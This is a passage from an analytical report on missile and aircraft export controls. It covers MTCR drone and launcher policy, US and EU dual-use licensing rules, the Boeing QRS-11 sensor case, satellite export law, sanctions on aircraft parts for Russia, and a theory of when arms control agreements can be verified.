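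For several years the United States opposed sales of rocket technology on principle, and it persuaded France not to sell rocket engine technology to Brazil and India. President Clinton's administration relaxed the policy in September 1993. A country that gave up its offensive long-range missiles could then join the regime, keep its space launchers and ask other members for parts. Jon Kyl, then a member of Congress, called the possible results "potentially disastrous", and other critics said the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket".

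Brazil joined on these terms in 1995 and kept its satellite launcher, which had been one of the regime's main targets. Despite fears, the launcher has not been turned into a missile. It never reached orbit, and an explosion on the pad in 2003 killed 21 people. Argentina and South Africa had ended their launcher projects before they joined.

The 1993 change had limited effect in practice. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, Wilson and Swope (2025) argue that the United States turned the presumption of denial into "a policy of denial" and would not encourage launcher programmes that began after 1987, even in other member countries. They say this pushed allies such as South Korea towards Russian suppliers. South Korea's first rocket to reach orbit, in 2013, had a Russian first stage.

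### Large drones

Drones caused more trouble for the regime than launchers did. In 1987 the negotiators knew drones mainly as gunnery targets and camera carriers. By the 2010s large drones did much of the work of crewed aircraft and air forces wanted to buy them, but the regime still put them in the same class as nuclear cruise missiles.

In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. After more than two years of discussion some members still would not agree, and one objection is enough to block a change. On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the rule for its own exports. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones affected. Cruise missiles stayed under the old rule whatever their speed. Without that exception, the new rule would have covered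 the Tomahawk, which flies at about 670 km/h in Lewis and Postol's calculation.

Christopher Ford, the official responsible, defended the policy in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He argued that a presumption of denial is not a ban, because good reasons can overcome it, just as evidence can overcome the presumption of innocence in court. He is right about the meaning of "presumption", but the policy is harder to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that governments will approve Category I exports "only on rare occasions", because it sets a standing rule for a whole class of aircraft.

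President Biden took a different approach on 3 January 2025, based on the buyer instead of the machine. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, he told officials in a memorandum to be more flexible when reviewing certain Category I missiles, drones and satellite launchers for partners with strong export controls. The memorandum did not allow the sale of complete production facilities. The government did not publish a list of these partners, and Wilson and Swope could infer only that the partners included Australia and the United Kingdom, and probably India.

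The largest change for drones came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone export requests much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The Reuters report *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) compared the new treatment to that of the F-16. The decision could allow a sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025).

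The United States made all three changes alone, and none of them altered the regime's list. At the start of 2026, the MTCR still listed the Reaper in Category I, although US policy treated it as comparable to a fighter. Changing the list to match US policy would require the consent of every member, including Russia.

### The arguments over looser rules

One argument for the changes is that if the United States refuses to sell a large drone, the customer can buy one from China, which is not a member of the regime and attaches fewer conditions. The sale then goes ahead without American supervision, and the customer forms ties with China. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American think tank on air power, also argues that the rules keep useful drones from allies. The reasons the official gave in 1987 for exempting crewed aircraft now fit most large drones quite well, since they are slow and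 many countries make them.

Karako wants to go much further. He thinks the United States should approve missile sales to its closest allies by default and help them build factories. He argues that an ally that can't get good conventional missiles may start to consider nuclear ones. The argument is serious, but one of his examples is weak. He says Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones in February 2022 because of the MTCR. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so an American drone of the same size would not have been in Category I either. Turkey also belongs to the regime and sold the TB2 under its rules.

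Opponents want to keep standards that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes as "widely regarded as effective". A more serious problem is that the regime is voluntary, so only its members' shared reading of the text holds it together. If the United States can decide by itself that a drone is really an aircraft, Russia can decide that one of its missiles is something else, and the United States will be in a weak position to object.

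Exempting drones also makes it harder to say what a cruise missile is. The 1987 rules distinguished aircraft from cruise missiles by whether they carried a pilot, which anyone could check. The distinction now depends on whether an uncrewed aircraft is meant to come back. Landing gear is good evidence of that, but the owner of a Reaper could still send it on a one-way flight with a heavy bomb. It would be a slow, conspicuous and expensive cruise missile, so the risk in selling Reapers is modest. Fast, stealthy combat drones, which are more like fighters than the Reaper is, pose a greater risk, and the 2020 policy deliberately left them in Category I.

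### Did the regime slow missile programmes?

The best evidence that the regime's controls worked comes from Argentina. The Condor II was supposedly a satellite launcher, but as a missile it would have had a range of 800 to 1,000 km. In July 1988 American intelligence found that the project ultimately aimed to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Companies in several member countries had been helping, as had companies in Sweden and Switzerland, which were then outside the regime. Members tightened their controls, the United States pressed Argentina, and in 1990 Argentina announced the end of the project. Bowen gives the embargo much of the credit and reports that it also nearly halted work on Brazil's launcher.

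The South African case is less clear. The government said it gave up its launcher partly to join the regime and partly because the rocket would never make money. But South Africa was also dismantling its nuclear weapons and emerging from international isolation at the time, so it might have stopped anyway.

A wider comparison by the analyst Aaron Karp supports the same conclusion as Argentina's case. In the mid-1990s, the missile programmes of Iran, Iraq and North Korea were still largely limited to technology from two old Soviet missiles, the Scud and the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile. Only Brazil, Israel and India had got further, and all three had started early enough to get Western help before 1987. One would expect this pattern if imports mattered and the regime restricted them, but it is not proof, because the countries that started late were also poorer or under other sanctions.

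In 1995, US intelligence agencies relied on the MTCR when they predicted that, for the next 15 years, no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the mainland United States. A review panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said that the estimate placed "too much of a burden" on a voluntary arrangement. The forecast held, but North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017 despite the MTCR and UN sanctions.

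Suppliers outside the regime were its main weakness from the start. China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km in 1988, and North Korea sold Iran and Syria Scuds and the means to make them. Bowen found that by 1993 North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles above the limit. That was a real achievement for the members, but a determined buyer could still turn to North Korea.

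The regime probably delayed countries that depended on imported rocket parts by years, but slowed those with their own industry or a friendly supplier much less. It was less effective against cruise missiles, whose parts are easier to find. Its task has since become harder because Iran and North Korea, which members once tried to keep from getting missile technology, now make enough to export, and both have supplied weapons to Russia. The MTCR's guidelines restrict what members sell, so they do not stop Russia, a member since 1995, from buying.

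## How do export lists sort parts and know-how?

The MTCR exempts airliners, but some airliner parts would be useful in a missile, and airliner makers know things that would help a missile designer. Export lists classify parts and know-how separately from complete machines. They do so partly by performance and partly by original purpose, so two sensors that work equally well can need different licences if one was first developed for a weapon.

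### Two American lists and a European one

The US State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers weapons and closely related items, and enforces it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department keeps a separate list of dual-use goods. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, describes the Commerce controls as generally much less strict and more transparent.

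Cruise missiles and satellite launchers are on the munitions list. Airliners are on the Commerce list, and exporting them rarely requires a licence unless the buyer's country is under sanctions. A company that makes anything on the munitions list must register with the State Department every year, even if it never exports, and its engineers need permission to share a design with a foreigner.

Commerce approves most of what companies ask to export. In the 2002 financial year, it approved 775 applications for missile-related items, worth $1.57 billion, and denied 93, worth $9.2 million. Expensive navigation units for aircraft accounted for much of the approved value. Under *Missile technology*, in the 2004 Code of Federal Regulations, officials look more favourably on navigation equipment and jet engines for crewed aircraft if the quantity is right for replacement parts. For example, an airline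 with twenty aircraft might reasonably order five navigation units as spares, but not 500.

The European Union has one dual-use list, in Regulation 2021/821, but national governments issue the licences. The list combines items from several international arrangements, including the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Commerce list draws on the same arrangements and shares much of the EU's numbering, so the code for a navigation item starts with a 7 in both. European governments license weapons separately, under their own laws.

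The two systems differ most in how they treat goods after export. The United States claims authority over many foreign products that contain American parts, and a foreign owner may need American permission to resell them. For example, a French company that buys an American component may need US approval to sell its own product to Brazil. The EU makes no such general claim about European parts, so an American company usually doesn't need French approval to sell a product that contains a French component.

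### A fuel valve and the "specially designed" test

The munitions list can't name every pipe and bracket in a weapon, so some entries cover any part "specially designed" for a listed item. According to slides by the law firm GW Thompson Law, all such parts for the B-2 bomber and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, among other aircraft, stay under ITAR.

Suppose a company makes a fuel valve for the F-35. Under the test in eCFR's *Specially designed* (text as of August 2026), an item is controlled if development gave it the particular properties that let it reach the performance described in the list. A part is also controlled if it is for use in or with a listed weapon, however ordinary the part is. This second rule covers the valve, so it is controlled unless a release applies.

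| Ground for release | Does it free the valve? |
|---|---|
| The State Department has ruled that the part belongs under the Commerce rules | Yes, if the company applies for a ruling and wins |
| The part is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar item | No |
| An equivalent part is in use in a product that has reached production and is not on the munitions list | Yes, if an airliner in production has a valve with the same function, performance, form and fit |
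| The developers knew that the part would serve both listed and unlisted products | Yes, if documents from the time prove it |
| The developers had no particular product or type of product in mind | No, because they had the F-35 in mind |

To use the releases based on what the developers knew, a company needs proof from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent applications. A company that planned for both markets but kept no records can't use them. A valve designed for the F-35 and later used in an airliner seems to stop counting as a military part once the airliner is in production. Until then, the airliner's makers would have to treat it as one, which gives them a good reason to choose a different valve.

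A part that falls outside the munitions list may still need a Commerce licence. Commerce applies a similar test, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* explains that some entries on the Commerce list are catch-alls, which cover parts without naming them. One such entry covers many parts for older military aircraft such as the F-16.

The test dates from a reform that President Obama began in 2009. Under the earlier rules, according to the trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, a quarter-inch washer became a munitions item if a Boeing supplier enlarged it to three eighths of an inch for a military project. The supplier then had to register, at a cost of at least $2,250 a year, and keep the drawings away from foreign employees. The new test exempts washers of every size from these rules without giving away US military secrets.

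### Munitions parts inside civilian products

A part on the munitions list keeps that status when a manufacturer builds it into something else. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) confirms that ITAR has no minimum level below which officials ignore such a part, and no general exception for civilian products. A single munitions part can therefore bring a complete airliner under the State Department's authority.

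Commerce's rules generally don't cover a foreign product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, although the limit is 10% for a few destinations and zero for some sensitive items. The EU asks whether the listed component is the product's "principal element" and whether removing it is feasible. Officials consider the component's quantity, value and the know-how it represents.

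A $2,000 sensor makes up 0.003% of the price of a $60 million airliner. That share would be too small to count under the EU rule or the usual Commerce rule, but under ITAR the sensor would mean the whole aircraft needed a munitions licence.

Van Atta and colleagues warned that the see-through rule could come to cover many more products. The munitions list covered computer chips that could withstand a certain amount of radiation, because such chips are useful in nuclear weapons and in space. Ordinary chips were becoming more resistant to radiation as manufacturers made them smaller, though no one intended this. The researchers thought Japanese video games and European mobile phones could end up under US munitions rules within a few years.

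### Boeing's motion sensor

The QRS-11 is a sensor about an inch across that measures how fast an object is turning. The Maverick missile used it for guidance, and in 1993 the State Department decided it had "significant military utility" and belonged on the munitions list. The French company Thales also put it in a standby instrument that pilots use if their main displays fail. According to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*, several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer types carried that instrument.

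Between 2000 and 2003 Boeing exported 94 airliners containing the sensor, including 19 to China, without munitions licences, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). The State Department told Boeing to stop, but the company continued deliveries because its lawyers advised that the department had no authority over the exports. In autumn 2003 two 737s could leave for China only because President Bush signed a last-minute waiver. The Washington Times (2004) reported that two senior members of Congress wrote to the secretary of state that they were "deeply troubled" by the decision to export military items to China.

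Boeing argued that an enemy who wanted the sensor would have easier ways to get it than buying a jet and taking it apart. The numbers support this argument. Each instrument held three sensors, according to Arms Control Wonk's *BOING! State Department May Hit Boeing for 47 LARGE* (2005), so the 19 aircraft sent to China contained 57. Removing them all would have disabled the standby instruments of 19 expensive airliners.

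The State Department had a better case about Boeing's conduct. It accused the company of making false statements and ignoring orders, and three earlier settlements had failed to bring Boeing into compliance. In March 2006 Boeing agreed to accept an outside overseer for two years and pay $15 million, out of a possible $43 million. This was one of the larger fines up to then for violating the Arms Export Control Act. The 94 aircraft contained 282 sensors worth less than $2,000 each, or less than $564,000 in total, so the fine was more than 26 times their value. Goodrich and L-3 paid another $7 million between them, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006).

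By then the government had changed the rule for this kind of sensor only. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) moved one version to Commerce if it was inside a civil standby instrument or on its way to a factory that would install it in one. A foreign airliner carrying the sensor still came under US rules, however small the aircraft's American content. Airlines and manufacturers then asked about other instruments, so the bureau's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) added main flight instruments and automatic flight controls. Commerce removed the last special controls at the end of 2016, when officials believed that none of these sensors was still on the munitions list.

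The lawyer who writes Export Law Blog called it absurd to require a licence for an airliner because of a $2,000 part. The 2004 and 2007 rules dealt with this but sensibly kept the know-how for making the sensor, the QRS-11, under State Department control, since a country that could make the sensor would not need to remove it from airliners.

### Communications satellites

In January 1995 and February 1996, Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying satellites made by the American companies Hughes and Loral. The 1996 rocket crashed near the launch site and killed people in a village. Engineers from both companies helped investigate, partly because insurers wanted answers before covering more launches. After the 1996 crash, American reviewers told the Chinese that they might be looking for the fault in the wrong part of the guidance system. A congressional committee later concluded that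 this advice had helped China find the real cause, and that the same knowledge could make its missiles more reliable.

Congress moved communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce list to the munitions list in March 1999. Loral settled the government's charges for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

The committee was mainly worried about advice on rockets, but the new law covered satellites everywhere, including those not launched on Chinese rockets. A company now needed State Department approval to give technical data to a customer in Canada. A Pentagon representative had to attend meetings with foreigners, with possible exceptions for close allies, and Congress had to be notified of contracts worth more than $50 million. The change largely stopped China from launching American satellites, which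 also ended most opportunities to give advice on rockets. A ban on such launches could have achieved that without restricting sales to Canada.

American companies blamed the change for their European competitors' success. Van Atta and colleagues assembled a database of satellite sales and found that US manufacturers' share of the world market for large communications satellites fell from 68% in 1995–1999 to 58% in 2000–2006, while the European share rose from 19% to 28%. The Economist reported a much larger drop in the American share of satellite technology, from 83% to 50% in 2008.

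Van Atta and colleagues doubted that export controls caused much of the fall they measured. Two European companies had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, and worldwide demand slumped around 1999 because new satellites could do much more and lasted longer. Market shares also vary widely from year to year because few satellites are sold. The American share was 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006, so a ten-point difference between two averages is weak evidence.

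The researchers' evidence about individual customers is more informative. The Canadian operator Telesat had bought fifteen American satellites before 1999 but ordered its next three from a European company, and told an American supplier that export controls were the reason. It was the only major customer they found that had permanently moved away from American suppliers. Arabsat also gave ITAR as its reason for not buying American satellites, but it had never bought one before.

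Estimates of the money lost differ just as much. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Companies in a later Commerce Department survey estimated that they lost between $1 billion and $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. Both estimates came from an industry that wanted looser controls, and neither can show which sales would have gone to Europe anyway.

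European companies saw an opportunity in the American rules. The Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without American munitions parts, and Chinese rockets launched several. But an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly treated some of its electronic parts as outside ITAR, and some of these ended up in Chinese satellites. Aeroflex agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million.

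In January 2013 Congress allowed the president to take satellites off the munitions list, and most commercial ones returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China for launch stayed in place. The result was close to the narrower rule Congress could have adopted in 1998.

### Know-how and the 787

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel recommended that export controls focus more on the knowledge needed to design and make products, and less on the finished products. An airline can fly a composite wing for twenty years without learning how to make one. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) similarly places the critical technology of airliners in "the design, materials, and manufacturing processes".

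Boeing had worked with carbon-fibre composites on the B-2 bomber in the 1980s. When it designed the 787, the first large airliner made mostly of composites, Fortune wrote that the aircraft had more in common with a B-2 than with a riveted aluminium airliner. This overlap was a problem because Boeing planned to have foreign partners make much of the 787, and it might need State Department approval to show them any method that came from the bomber. Boeing reportedly kept military know-how out of the 787 deliberately.

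Van Atta and colleagues support the reports in general terms. They explain that the State Department usually treats technology as military if the Pentagon paid to develop or test it, even decades ago. Companies call this "ITAR tainting". Major aircraft manufacturers banned tainted technology from their products and spent tens of millions of dollars to separate military from civilian work and retest old methods for civil use. It is harder to establish how much useful knowledge the 787's engineers gave up, because a company that repeats old research doesn't usually publish a comparison.

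The Pentagon also lost potential savings on composites. It had run a $150 million programme to make them cheaper, with industry paying half. Aircraft companies were reluctant to use the results because of their military origin, so the armed forces could not benefit from the lower prices that airliner production might have brought.

Boeing gave foreign companies a large share of the work on the 787. Mitsubishi of Japan made the wing and did much of its design, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing shares work, but guards its secrets* (2007). AVIC-1, then China's leading maker of civil and military aircraft, was a partner in making composite structures. The Commerce Department controlled the know-how that Boeing could share, and industry estimated that this added millions of dollars to supply-chain costs. The carbon fibre itself mostly needed no licence. The Pentagon accounted for nearly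 half of American demand for carbon fibre at the height of the Cold War, but only 9% by 1999.

Controls on know-how are harder to enforce than controls on parts because an export can be a conversation or a downloaded file. In 1998 Boeing paid $10 million for sharing sensitive technology with its Russian, Ukrainian, Norwegian and German partners in Sea Launch, a company that launched rockets from a floating platform. In 2024 Boeing settled another case for $51 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments*, 2024). The violations, which Boeing reported itself, included illegal exports to foreign employees and contractors in more than 15 countries. A compliance specialist had also forged an export licence.

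### Speed and altitude limits on navigation receivers

Anyone can receive satellite navigation signals, so governments control the receivers. An older American rule put a receiver on the munitions list if it could work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (515 m/s) or more. The MTCR and Commerce lists now set a simpler limit of 600 m/s for receivers in aircraft and rockets. Manufacturers usually comply through software that stops the receiver from giving a position above the limit.

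| Machine | Typical speed | Within the 600 m/s limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 drone | Under 56 m/s | Yes |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Up to about 245 m/s | Yes |
| Airliner | About 250 m/s | Yes |
| Cruise missile at three times the speed of sound | About 900 to 1,000 m/s | No |
| Ballistic missile with a range of 300 km | 1,700 m/s when its engine stops | No |
| Satellite launcher | 7,800 m/s in orbit | No |

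The 600 m/s speed limit separates airliners well from launchers and ballistic missiles. Ignoring air resistance, even a ballistic missile with a range of only about 37 km must reach that speed. But most cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner, so an ordinary receiver works in them. Separate entries cover receivers that can read encrypted military signals or work with special antennas that resist jamming. Those features better distinguish a cruise missile from an airliner, although civil aircraft increasingly need protection from jamming too.

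The limit also affects harmless users. The old rule applied only when a receiver was above both a set speed and a set altitude, but some manufacturers switch their receivers off above either one, so hobbyists who send slow balloons to 30 km have to choose their receivers carefully. A rocket company with the right licence can buy an unrestricted receiver, and a skilled engineer can write receiver software without the limit, so the limit mainly hinders people who depend on cheap finished products.

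### Engines for China's C919

Governments can also control goods by their user. Under the EU regulation, an authority can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. The US Commerce Department can send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular customer. Governments can therefore stop an ordinary part from reaching a missile factory without restricting every airline that uses it.

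It also makes the controls easy to use for bargaining. The C919 is a Chinese airliner that competes with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. It uses the LEAP-1C engine, made by a joint venture between the American company GE Aerospace and France's Safran. In late May 2025, after China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, the US government suspended licences to supply engine technology to the C919's manufacturer, COMAC. In early July, as the two governments put a trade truce into effect, the Commerce Department told GE it could resume deliveries.

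In 2020 some American officials wanted to block the engines on security grounds because Chinese engineers might copy them, but President Trump publicly opposed the idea and said he wanted China to buy American engines. Copying a modern engine from a finished example is very difficult, since its turbine blades depend on alloys, coatings and casting methods that measurements alone don't reveal. Nothing about the engine or COMAC changed during the roughly five-week suspension. The timing strongly suggests that the United States was using the licences to pressure China over rare earths.

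The suspension was too short to explain most of the C919's production problems. COMAC cut its 2025 delivery target from 75 aircraft to 25. But the suspension gave China another reason to finish its own engine, the CJ-1000A. If that engine succeeds, the United States will lose engine sales and will no longer be able to pressure China by threatening to block them.

### Aircraft parts for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned sales of aircraft and aircraft parts to Russia, along with maintenance and insurance. The United States required licences for the same kinds of goods and refused nearly all applications. Russian airlines then had several hundred Airbuses and Boeings, many of them leased from foreign companies. Most of the leased aircraft stayed in Russia after the companies cancelled the leases.

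The ban interrupted safety oversight as well as supplies. Bermuda, where many of the leased aircraft were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates in March 2022 because its inspectors could no longer be sure the aircraft were safe. Russia put the aircraft on its own register, often without the owners' consent. In June the UN aviation agency, ICAO, warned other governments of a significant concern about Russia's safety oversight.

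Aircraft parts kept reaching Russian airlines through countries that included Turkey, China, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates. Reuters found customs records of at least $1.2 billion worth between May 2022 and June 2023. Airlines also took parts from grounded aircraft and had repairs done in Russia or Iran. These methods kept most of the fleet flying, but even a genuine part is a risk without its full maintenance records.

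The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that flying became less safe. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, counted roughly 200 incidents on passenger aircraft in 2024, about 30% more than in 2023. Many involved engine or landing-gear faults. This count depends on what airlines and journalists report, and most incidents hurt nobody. In September 2023, a Ural Airlines A320 had a hydraulic fault, ran short of fuel on the way to another airport and landed in a field. Everyone survived, and the crew's fuel decisions contributed as much as the fault did.

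Between the ban and the end of 2025, no passenger died in a crash of an Airbus or Boeing flown by a Russian airline. Fatal accidents are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the planes are still as safe as before. Suppose Russian airlines make 600,000 flights a year in Western jets, and one such flight in 3 million would normally end in a fatal accident. Over four years, the expected number of fatal accidents is 0.8. If the ban doubled the risk, the expected number would be 1.6, and there would still be about a 20% chance of having none.

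In the worst Russian crash of 2025, a Soviet-built Antonov An-24 about 50 years old crashed in July near Tynda, in the far east of the country, killing all 48 people on board. The ban did not cut off parts for this aircraft, and early suspicion fell on a crew error in poor visibility. But sanctions have also delayed the new Russian aircraft meant to replace such old ones, so they may increase the danger even on routes that Western jets never flew.

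Russia asked ICAO in 2025 for relief from the sanctions, arguing that they endanger passengers. Supporters of the ban correctly answer that Russia can ground any aircraft it can't maintain, and it is Russia's decision to keep flying them. But grounding them could leave people in remote parts of Siberia with no practical way to travel. The United States has shown that it will lift this kind of restriction in exchange for concessions. In September 2025, just after Russia's ally Belarus released 52 prisoners, the United States lifted sanctions on the Belarusian airline Belavia so that it could buy parts for its Boeings.

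## Why do the three machines end up under different rules?

Airliners, launchers and cruise missiles have different safety rules because they endanger different people. The security rules are harder to explain. The Allies stopped limiting the performance of German airliners in 1926, and the missile treaties of the 1970s did not restrict satellite launchers. But in 1987 the founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) put launchers in the same class as ballistic missiles, while exempting fighters that can carry nuclear bombs.

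Vaynman and Volpe think much depends on what governments can check. Two rivals may both want to limit a weapon but fail to agree because inspections would reveal too much. The severity of this problem depends on the technology's distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use it).

### Detection and disclosure

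A government that limits its own weapons wants to be sure that the other side does the same. If the weapon looks like a civilian machine, satellite photographs may not be enough, so the government will want inspectors on the ground. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology is by its appearance, how far its civilian and military development overlap, whether civilian and military users operate it differently, and how quickly someone could convert it. Slow conversion helps because it gives other governments more time to notice.

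But inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. If a treaty banned armed drones and let inspectors into civilian drone factories, they could confirm that nobody was fitting weapons. They would also learn how many drones the country could build in a war and how its best commercial models work. Vaynman and Volpe rate a technology's integration by its range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies spread further. An inspection could expose more secrets when the technology has more uses.

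| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: governments can check without exposing much | Modest prospects: governments need close inspections but can tolerate them |
| **Many uses** | Modest prospects: inspections would expose too much, but governments can mostly do without them | "Dead zone": governments need close inspections and can't tolerate them |

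Space weapons moved from the best of these positions to the worst. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. Satellites then had only a few uses, and American officials were confident that they could tell a harmless Soviet satellite from a bomb. By the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union depended on satellites for much more, and spacecraft could approach and dock with one another, an ability that could be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

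The two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that the shuttle was civilian, but they struggled to suggest how the Soviet Union could check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help, but that disclosing information about American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk". (Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to end up in the dead zone too.)

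### Twenty-four weapon technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used in modern times as a weapon or to carry one. Scholars had no agreed list, so they compared several existing ones and checked them against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies. They split five of these, including rockets and drones, into two periods each because the technologies had changed so much, which made 29 cases.

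They wrote a history of each case, following a code book that Vaynman and Volpe published in an online appendix. The researcher defines the technology, traces its development, rates it high or low on each quality, and then looks at what governments tried to agree. Military and civilian integration are rated separately. The outcome covers both whether governments reached an agreement and how it handled inspections, because the theory makes predictions about both.

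These are their ratings for the machines most relevant here:

| Technology | Period | Easy to distinguish? | Military uses | Civilian uses | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with fixed wings | 1903–2020 | Yes | Many | Many | Limits on military aircraft, with few or restricted inspections |
| Cruise missiles | 1944–2020 | Yes | Many | None | Limits, with few or temporary inspections |
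| Drones | 1982–2006 | Yes | Many | Few | Export controls |
| Drones | 2006–2020 | No | Many | Many | Nothing new |
| Long-range rockets | 1944–1970 | No | Few | Few | Nothing |
| Long-range rockets | 1970–2020 | Yes | Few | Few | Several treaties, some with inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for the theory in 23 of the 29 cases, moderate support in one, and no cases that counted against it. The other five were neutral, often because a victor had imposed the limits on a defeated country.

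### Aircraft and cruise missiles

A treaty can limit combat aircraft and ignore airliners if observers can tell them apart. Several agreements do this, while restricting inspectors to protect other secrets. The 1953 Korean armistice let inspectors count aircraft only at named ports of entry. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel confined inspections to certain zones. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed wider inspections but limited their timing and location.

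However, the rating for aircraft is too simple. Vaynman and Volpe write that military aircraft "have always been distinct from their civilian counterparts", but just after the First World War most German civil aircraft were former warplanes. Aircraft of the 1920s belong in the dead zone, or close to it. This correction is consistent with the theory, because the only limits of that period were those the Allies imposed on Germany, and the voluntary plans of the 1930s failed.

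Cruise missiles are easy to recognise once deployed, but armed forces keep them alongside many other weapons. Under the theory, governments should therefore avoid long-term inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 fits this prediction well. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both ballistic and cruise, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Officials on both sides worried that inspectors would use their visits to look at other weapons. They agreed to let inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed and return for a limited period, which ended in 2001. After that, each country relied on its own intelligence.

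In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia later said the missile could fly only 480 km. Photographs could not settle the argument, because a cruise missile's range depends on how much fuel it carries. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Both governments knew it was a missile, so the dispute did not concern civilian technology.

The Shahed-136 is harder for the theory to place. It should be easy to distinguish as a cruise missile but hard to distinguish as a drone of the 2020s, and the two ratings lead to different predictions. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some scholars expect the line between drones and cruise missiles to blur. Their rating for cruise missiles depends largely on an unusual airframe and a military launch platform, so it will become less reliable if more weapons have propellers and take off from ordinary trucks.

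### What changed for rockets around 1970

In December 1962, American intelligence analysts reported that they had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme but couldn't separate it from the missile programme, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. They quoted a Soviet scientist who said there was "no distinction" between military and civilian space projects. American practice was similar. Because of this overlap, the 1964 American plan to freeze missile numbers needed inspectors at space factories and launches.

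Over the next few years, armed forces moved their missiles off open pads and into concrete silos spread over remote areas. Each hardened site for the American Titan II cost $78 million in 2022 dollars, nearly four times as much as the missile inside it. The silos provided protection from nuclear attack, which a satellite launcher doesn't need. Later, armed forces put some missiles on heavy vehicles that could carry, raise and fire them. The two superpowers' space programmes had no use for these vehicles either.

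Space rockets, meanwhile, grew larger to lift heavier payloads. They kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with towers, fuel tanks and many support vehicles. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two Soviet programmes apart. In the negotiations that led to the first strategic arms agreements, the United States stopped asking for inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe accept the obvious rival explanation, better satellite cameras, as part of the answer, but argue that the rockets and their bases also had to change. Their best evidence is the 1962 report, written when analysts could already see Soviet launch sites but could not tell what the rockets were for. The two causes are hard to separate completely, though, because a silo shows that a rocket is a missile only if someone can find the silo.

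The negotiators had also stopped trying to limit missile production and turned to limiting silos and launch tubes instead. A rocket stage in a factory was probably no easier to identify in 1972 than in 1964. The term "distinguishable" therefore fits a deployed missile force better than an individual rocket.

This difference explains why the missile treaties could exclude launchers but the MTCR could not. Treaty negotiators could count missiles that were already in silos, but an export official has to decide whether to approve a rocket stage before the buyer has built a silo or a launch pad, when the stage could still be used in either a missile or a launcher.

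Vaynman and Volpe think that civilian and military rockets could again become harder to tell apart. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the two largely in parallel, but production ties between them are closer in China, Iran and North Korea. China and Iran have also launched satellites from mobile launchers, which removes one of the clearest differences, and in January 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuel satellite rocket. Vaynman and Volpe still rate rockets as distinguishable because observers have so far been able to tell the launches apart, and because converting a launch vehicle takes considerable work.

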